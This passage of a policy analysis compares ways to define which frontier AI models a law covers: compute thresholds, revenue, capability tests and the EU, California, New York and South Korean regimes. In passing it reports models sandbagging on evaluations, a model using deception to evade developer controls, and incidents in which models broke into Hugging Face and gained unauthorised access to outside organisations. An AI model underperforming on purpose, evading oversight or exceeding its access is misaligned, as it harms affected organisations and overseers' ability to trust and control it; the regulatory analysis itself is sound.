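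Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because the newest dangers would probably appear there first. That is a good reason to regulate the largest developers, but it does not justify exempting all others.

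Revenue is a worse measure than spending because a developer can spend billions before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligence, could come close to its goal with hardly any revenue. In *what counts as an ai startup*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers revenue to compute or training cost for separating start-ups from large developers, but it invests in start-ups and so has a stake in the answer.

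### Relying on what a developer says

Regulators can get earlier warning from a developer's public target than from any test. The word "express" in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover OpenAI's research, since OpenAI's charter states the aim. "Foreseeable" matters more, because without it a developer could escape the duty by removing the stated aim from its website. A regulator could infer a foreseeable aim from budgets, job advertisements and documents for investors. The plan for recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's prospectus would probably be enough to show such an aim.

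Reasonable people could disagree about what a company should have foreseen, so its aim of building human-level AI is a better basis for a duty to report than for a heavy penalty. Regulators also can't tell from this aim whether the company is close to succeeding.

A developer's own danger label is an even less suitable trigger. If the Critical label had brought an automatic legal ban on release, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to interpret the label's definition narrowly and not apply it to Astra. The California experts cite an earlier New York AI rule that had the same problem. Companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them, and many showed no sign of complying.

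### Why capability is hard to write into law

Tested capability is closer to what legislators care about than compute or spending, but several things can go wrong with the tests.

Tests can confirm that a model has an ability, such as writing a working exploit, but they may miss one that a differently worded request would have revealed. A model that passes a test may also become dangerous within months as developers fine-tune it or give it better tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such changes can improve a finished model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

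A model may also score below its actual ability on tests. Its developer could choose tests on which it does badly or train it to fail them. The model might also deliberately underperform without its developer intending it, which researchers call sandbagging.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law that applies only after a developer has found a dangerous ability would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing what their models can do. The public depends on those investigations. Anthropic learned from its own tests how well Mythos Preview could write exploits, and a company that expected such a result to delay its product might run fewer tests.

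Finally, test results come too late to trigger some duties. If a law requires strong security only after a test reveals a dangerous ability, a thief may already have copied the model by then.

A legislator can reduce these problems by making the tests compulsory, giving outsiders access to run them and punishing concealment. The law could also presume a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. A developer would then gain nothing by avoiding the tests. But this presumption would also restrict many harmless models, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

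### When the penalty is prison

Legal triggers need to be clearest when a mistake can send someone to prison. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call such a system AGI, not superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

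The summary does not specify which people, how many tasks or how consistent the performance must be. A prosecutor could point out that the best models beat the average person on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of questions that are easy for people, and the defence could reply that no model met the employee standard on any of Epoch AI's work tasks. This definition would invite a legal challenge, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

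Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Supporters who want development to stop may not mind that breadth, but a criminal law also has to let people know beforehand whether they are about to break it, and a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. It would be fairer to punish a developer for starting a training run above a stated amount of compute without a licence, because the developer can calculate in advance how much compute the run will use. The licensing agency could then judge the model's abilities.

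### What each mistake costs

Suppose 4 of 20 advanced models are dangerous, but nobody knows which. A compute rule covers 12 models, including all 4 dangerous ones, so it burdens 8 harmless models. A capability test applied to all 20 flags 5 models, of which 3 are dangerous, so it burdens 2 harmless models and misses 1 dangerous one.

Suppose full safeguards, such as tight security and a restricted release, cost $50 million per model, and testing costs $5 million per model. A two-stage rule uses compute to select the 12 models for testing and requires full safeguards only for those the test flags.

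| Rule | Models tested | Harmless models under full safeguards | Dangerous models missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 8 | 0 | $600 million |
| Test alone | 20 | 2 | 1 | $350 million |
| Compute, then test | 12 | 0 to 2 | 1 | $210 million to $310 million |
| Compute, then a more cautious test | 12 | 4 | 0 | $460 million |

The cost of the two-stage rule depends on whether the 12 models include the two harmless ones that the test flagged. If they include both, the rule costs 12 × $5 million + 5 × $50 million = $310 million. If they include neither, nobody tests those two, so only 3 models need safeguards and the rule costs $210 million.

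The two-stage rule is the cheapest, saving at least $290 million compared with the compute rule, but it misses the same dangerous model as the test alone. Damage of $300 billion would be severe harm by OpenAI's definition. If the missed model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing that much damage, and full safeguards would have prevented it, the expected cost of missing the model would be $300 million, enough to cancel the $290 million saving.

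A legislator worried about this can set the test to flag models on weaker evidence. In the last row, the more cautious test flags 8 of the 12 models, including all 4 dangerous ones. It costs more than the ordinary two-stage rule but less than requiring full safeguards for all 12. In practice, choosing how cautious to be is much harder, because nobody knows how many dangerous models a test has missed.

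Heim and Koessler support the two-stage rule because it matches the burden on developers to the strength of the evidence. Crossing a compute threshold is weak evidence of danger, so it should mainly require the developer to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions, such as protecting the weights. The developer could drop the precautions if the tests found nothing, while a worrying result would justify more expensive safeguards. The rule also reduces the incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, since the developer has to test the model whatever it suspects. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats compute as an initial filter for selecting models that need further scrutiny. American environmental regulators similarly check a contaminant's concentration before deciding whether to carry out a full risk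 assessment.

### Joining triggers with "and" or "or"

The two-stage rule fails if a dangerous model is below the compute threshold, because nobody tests it. A second trigger can help, but only if the law joins the two with "or". The Institute for Law & AI illustrates this with two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. The May 2024 version covered any model that exceeded a compute threshold, or that used enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above the threshold. The final version covered only models that exceeded the threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The May version would have covered small models as they became more capable, whereas cheaper computing would have left more and more models outside the final version.

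Joining the criteria with "or" works better for the first stage, where wrongly including a model leads to little more than a round of tests. A law could select every model above a compute threshold, every model from a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and any other model that experts ask the regulator to examine. The European Union's AI Act already has a scientific panel that can alert regulators to models below its compute threshold. Such a panel could alert the regulator to the start-up's hacking model if somebody noticed it.

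### Who may change the definition

Any numerical threshold in the law will eventually need to change, and the measure it uses may too. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became so fast that the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Later the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

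One solution is a definition that updates automatically as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This keeps the law focused on the newest models, but it would stop covering a dangerous model that fell more than a year behind the best, even though the model would be no less dangerous. A developer might also be unable to tell whether its model was covered if rivals kept their best models private.

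The Institute for Law & AI describes how Congress could write a general definition into the statute and leave an agency to fill in and update the details. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, while an agency has more expertise and can act faster. Even so, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and respond to comments, which takes from several months to several years, and White House review can add several more months. Congress can shorten these steps.

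Recent Supreme Court decisions make it important for Congress to state the agency's powers explicitly. Until the *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In 2011, for example, a court let the Department of Energy treat motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small electric motors", although manufacturers said the limit should be 1. Today a court could decide for itself which interpretation was better, unless Congress had given the department the power to define the term.

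The Court's "major questions" doctrine, which it first named in 2022, also requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. Suppose an agency had regulated frontier models by compute for ten years when someone invented a powerful kind of AI that needed very little compute. If the agency then switched to a capability threshold, a court might rule that Congress had never clearly allowed the switch. The statute should therefore explicitly let the agency change what the threshold measures as well as where it is set.

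Two policy analysts propose a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop and update a definition of frontier AI based on dangerous capabilities. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, wants a federal law that allows officials to designate models by capability in coordination with CAISI. CAISI is a sensible choice for the technical work, but someone with legal authority would still have to adopt its definition.

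To keep the power to update the law's definition of covered models from growing without limit, Arnold and Bernardo suggest regular reviews, public input and a clause stating the law's purpose. The clause could, for example, allow updates to add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a stated risk. A new definition could immediately apply reporting and security requirements to existing models, but the US Constitution forbids punishing someone for training a model that was legal to train at the time.

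## Applying laws that infer capability from training compute

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models to scrutinize most closely. A developer can usually work out in a few minutes whether its model exceeds a given threshold. Working out the resulting duties takes longer, because a developer may have a full set of duties for a model in the European Union and none for the same model in California.

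### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one. To predict each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, which brings the total to six operations.

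For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and 36% of California's 10<sup>26</sup>. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, was about this size. Doubling both the parameters and the data would quadruple the compute to 1.44 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above both thresholds.

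The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion per token, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Entering all 2 trillion parameters by mistake would give 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and wrongly put the model above California's threshold.

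Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces official examples of both methods. The formula gives 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another model took 370,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train, or 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That implies about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is roughly half of the H100's advertised peak, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. The hardware method suits an auditor who has the cloud bill but doesn't know the model's design.

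The formula covers only one training run, but the laws also count other computation. The EU's total includes computation used before release for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data. California's includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but its law does not mention artificial data. These additions can take a model over a legal threshold. If later training added 20 per cent to the model at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, its total would be 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the EU's rules for the most advanced models would apply.

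### How the European Union classifies a model

The EU's AI Act imposes basic duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models" and heavier ones on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model must therefore meet both criteria, being general-purpose and having systemic risk, before the heavier duties apply.

The first is generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission decided it was not feasible to list precisely the tasks such a model must perform. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while a model below the threshold can be if it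 is unusually versatile. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

The exception for narrow models leaves a gap. The hypothetical start-up's model, trained almost entirely on code, can break into a hospital's records server. It might meet the indicative criterion, because the Commission counts code as text. But if the model is good only at hacking, it is not a general-purpose model, and the Commission cannot place it in the systemic-risk category however dangerous it is. California's law has the same gap, because it covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general output.

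The second test is systemic risk. According to the European Commission's copy of *Article 51* of the Act, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has them, so the legal criterion is capability, and training compute determines who has the burden of proof.

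For the model with 400 billion parameters, the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* works as follows:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will cross it. Since a developer can calculate the total from its training plan, it will often have to notify before training ends. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.
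2. The developer may argue in the notification that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The argument has to draw on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Test results far below those of the leading models would be an obvious start.
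3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer loses, because it has to show that the risk is absent.
4. The Commission includes the model in a public list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

#### Models below the line

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that used less compute. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

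The annex thus adds tested capability and use, two of the other possible triggers, as alternatives to compute. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has up to 60 independent experts, who can request information and formally warn the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about a possible systemic risk (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The Commission appointed its members on June 1, 2026. Before then, the safeguard for dangerous models below the compute threshold depended entirely on the AI Office noticing them.

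### What the classification requires

A developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It also has the duties of every developer of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content.

The Act describes the four duties in broad terms. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply. Meta declined to sign it. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way.

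Under the Code, a signatory writes a safety framework with its own risk thresholds and applies it to its models. Developers must therefore have a framework if they have a model above the compute threshold, but what they must do about a particular model depends on the framework, which is based mainly on capability. The Code also requires frameworks to cover certain risks, including large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI stopped tracking in its own Preparedness Framework in 2025.

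Drafters and companies disagreed most about outside testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, explains that the Code requires third-party evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Companies objected that the Act itself never required outside evaluators. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for developers who cannot find experts could apply often, since few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities and developers already employ many of them.

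The Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, and order developers to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

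The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the details of model access. The Commission may ask for source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, and for more access than the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with developers during at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

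On paper, this is much more access than METR had at Anthropic, but the Commission cannot open an evaluation at will. According to The Next Web, the power applies after release, when a developer's documentation is insufficient or the scientific panel has issued an alert. OpenAI did not need the Commission's approval to release GPT-6 Astra.

#### From dialogue to formal requests

The European Commission began with informal pressure through its AI Office, which had held technical discussions with developers since 2025. The Commission's document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these discussions the first tool of choice. The formal powers are for cases in which discussion is not enough.

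On August 24, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, had found the office very cooperative before the requests.

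The Commission's language became sharper in September. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

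In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic over a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question was whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. On October 9, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

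By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a formal request already has some force, because an incomplete answer can justify an evaluation. Staffing is a more lasting problem. In the spring of 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

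#### The research exemption

The outcome of the October investigations may depend on a single clause. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing, and both companies' incidents happened during tests.

The clause is weakest as a defence for a model that the developer goes on to sell. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run, and a duty to notify before training ends would make little sense if the rules applied only after release. The defence is strongest for a model that never reaches customers, such as the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI has a serious argument that the Act did not cover that model.

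If the courts agree, the Act will not cover some of the most capable systems. A developer could use an unreleased model for its own AI research for months, and the Commission would have to rely on its authority over the models the developer sells.

### California's SB 53

California's law has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as broadly trained, general models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A developer cannot rebut this classification by showing that its model is mediocre, and models below the threshold are not frontier models, however capable they are.

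The law then divides developers by revenue. Any company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

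A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework that includes its capability thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model
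- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months

The last duty covers part of what the EU's research exemption may leave out. California's law applies to a model once the developer has trained it, even if no one outside the company can use it.

But its definition of harm is much narrower than the EU's. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Most reportable incidents require an actual death or injury, or harm on that scale. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so the best argument for reporting it would rely on a clause about models that use deception to get around their developer's controls. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. Under the EU's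 Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report.

#### When a company's own rules become binding

SB 53 makes large developers write their own rules, but does not specify how dangerous a model may be or what a developer must do about the danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This goes further than the ban on misleading statements, because the penalty does not require a false statement.

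A company that makes precise promises in its framework takes on more legal risk than one that does not. Suppose the framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model that reaches the framework's highest level of hacking ability. If the company releases such a model without the test, the violation is easy to prove. If the framework promises only "appropriate evaluation", the attorney general has to argue about what was appropriate. Lawyers will therefore prefer the vaguer wording.

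The company can also weaken a threshold first, which SB 53 allows as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That is more than companies had to do before, and it gives critics a public explanation to cite, but the company doesn't need any official to accept its reasons.

Enforcement also depends on which document contains a promise. Breaking a promise in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, is clearly a violation. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be enforceable only through the ban on misleading statements.

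SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up could use investors' money to train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, have only the lighter duties and face no civil penalty under the law for ignoring them. The maximum penalty for large developers, $1 million, is also small. It is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The EU's limit for a company of that size is roughly fifteen times as high and rises as the company grows, whereas California's is fixed. Bad publicity or a report from an employee will probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

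### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, is much closer to California's law.

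California and New York now use the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York also replaced its compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test. According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This requirement will exclude few models sold to the American public.

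New York requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework (Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*), so it will enforce a company's own rules, as California does. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment lowered these limits from $10 million and $30 million.

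New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but CSIS points out that the New York legislature removed protections for whistleblowers. The more important difference may be New York's new rulemaking office in its Department of Financial Services, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Unlike any equivalent body in California, this office could specify what an adequate framework contains, which would make it harder for companies to comply with vague promises.

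### South Korea's rule and the four laws compared

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government can order a developer to correct a violation and, if the developer refuses, fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

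| | European Union | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | At least 10<sup>26</sup>, with other conditions |
| Can a developer rebut it? | Yes | No | No | Not directly, but all the conditions must be met |
| Can officials add a smaller model? | Yes | No | Not under the definition in the law | No |
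| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the main duties | $500 million for the main duties | None for the safety duties |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won |
| Enforceable from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 22, 2026, with a grace period for fines |

### Whether the numbers are out of date

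CSIS counted the models above each threshold in May 2026, using Epoch AI's estimates. Three were above 10<sup>26</sup>: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. By this count, the EU's threshold covers about six times as many models as California's.

The upper count is probably too low because it includes no model from Anthropic or Google, neither of which routinely publishes its training compute. The Commission's list should be more reliable than any outsider's because developers give the Commission their estimates directly. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that observers expected tens of models to cross the EU's threshold within months.

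#### Better methods

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date in two ways. As developers spend more on training, models well behind the leaders cross it, which calls for raising it. Better training methods call for lowering it, because models with abilities that once required a huge training run can then stay below it.

Epoch AI has estimated that better methods roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance every eight months. If that rate held for the three years after EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, there were 4.5 halvings:

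10<sup>25</sup> / 2<sup>4.5</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> / 22.6 ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

A developer could then use less than a twentieth of the compute to match a model that had just reached the EU's threshold in 2023. The rate is uncertain, and it measures general performance, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may have fallen faster or more slowly.

Whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered depends on its purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. By that definition, a model that was impressive in 2023 no longer has them, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But someone worried about a particular danger, such as a model's ability to write a working exploit, would want to lower the threshold or stop relying on compute to detect that ability.

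Newer models are also not always trained with more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. If so, GPT-5 may not meet California's definition of a frontier model, even though GPT-4.5 does.

#### Computation after training

A developer can also improve a model's answers by giving it more time to reason. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> for the model with 400 billion parameters. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, with 50,000 tokens of reasoning each, it takes 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or 50,000 times as many.

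The model's legal total remains 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> in both cases because the laws count the computation used to build a model. They would count computation used to run the model only if the developer used the results to train a model further.

Adding the compute a model uses for reasoning to the training threshold would not work well, because the amount depends on the customer and the developer cannot know it before release. Evaluators can address the problem more directly by testing models with as much reasoning time as a determined attacker could afford. That helps only with models that somebody is obliged to test, so a small model that becomes dangerous when it reasons for a week could still escape attention. In the EU, the Commission could designate such a model as posing systemic risk, while California would need a new law to cover it.

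#### Who should move the line

Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The Act's official text of July 27, 2026, which includes that year's amendments, still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

The Act's thresholds appear intended to change. The Commission "shall" amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art, though it decides when an amendment is necessary. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the beginning of the Act, adds that the Commission should adjust the compute threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks (Mishcon de Reya).

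The case for raising the threshold is partly practical. If all 40 of the AI Office's safety staff only supervised the roughly eighteen models above it, there would be about two people per model. With 60 models, there would be two people for every three models. Supervising models far from the frontier also leaves the office less time for Astra. The threshold burdens developers more than the first filter Heim and Koessler had in mind, because crossing it brings the full set of duties unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

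Opponents of raising the threshold can answer that the Act already lets a developer argue for an exemption if its model is plainly behind the leaders, and that the developer knows more about the model than the Commission does. Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would also release most of the known models from the additional duties at once, including some that could be dangerous because of better training methods, and the Commission would have to find those itself.

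A higher compute threshold would be safer if the Commission introduced benchmarks at the same time, and the Act allows it to do both. The Commission could presume high-impact capabilities in any model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and in any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that reached a stated score on tests of hacking or biological knowledge. Developers whose models fell between the two thresholds and scored lower would have to run the tests but would not have to meet the other requirements for high-impact models. The Commission would need to rerun some of the tests itself to catch deliberately low scores.

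By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but changing them requires a new law. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

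The Commission can set a new threshold faster, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead, so a company designing a model for late 2027 has to guess which threshold will apply when the model is finished.

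## Applying a government capability test

A government that tested models for dangerous abilities would not have to infer those abilities from training compute. In 2026 the United States set out to test models for one such ability, hacking. Before the test was due, officials restricted new models from two companies without using it.

### The June 2 executive order

President Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out these steps:

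1. Several agencies develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, and CISA, the civilian agency for cybersecurity.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
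3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

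A developer can decline to take part. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The agencies had until August 1 to finish both the benchmark and the voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

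The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer hands over a model on October 1 and the government uses the whole period, the partners receive it on October 31. The order does not limit how long they may have it to themselves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a law firm, correctly describes the review as coming before public release but leaves out this period of partner-only access, which could last longer than the review.

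The designation also identifies models that the government wants people to use. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them.

Ropes & Gray, another law firm, considers it significant that an intelligence agency, not a civilian standards body, makes the determination. The NSA knows a great deal about breaking into computers, so it is well placed to judge whether a model can do it. But the government also gets up to a month with a powerful hacking tool before the developer's partners see it, and the NSA may want to use the tool for its own spying. Ropes & Gray expects that foreign developers who submit models could face objections in their home countries.

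### The ban on Fable and Mythos

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a different law. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

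Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The regulations let Commerce impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect and without first asking for public comment. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

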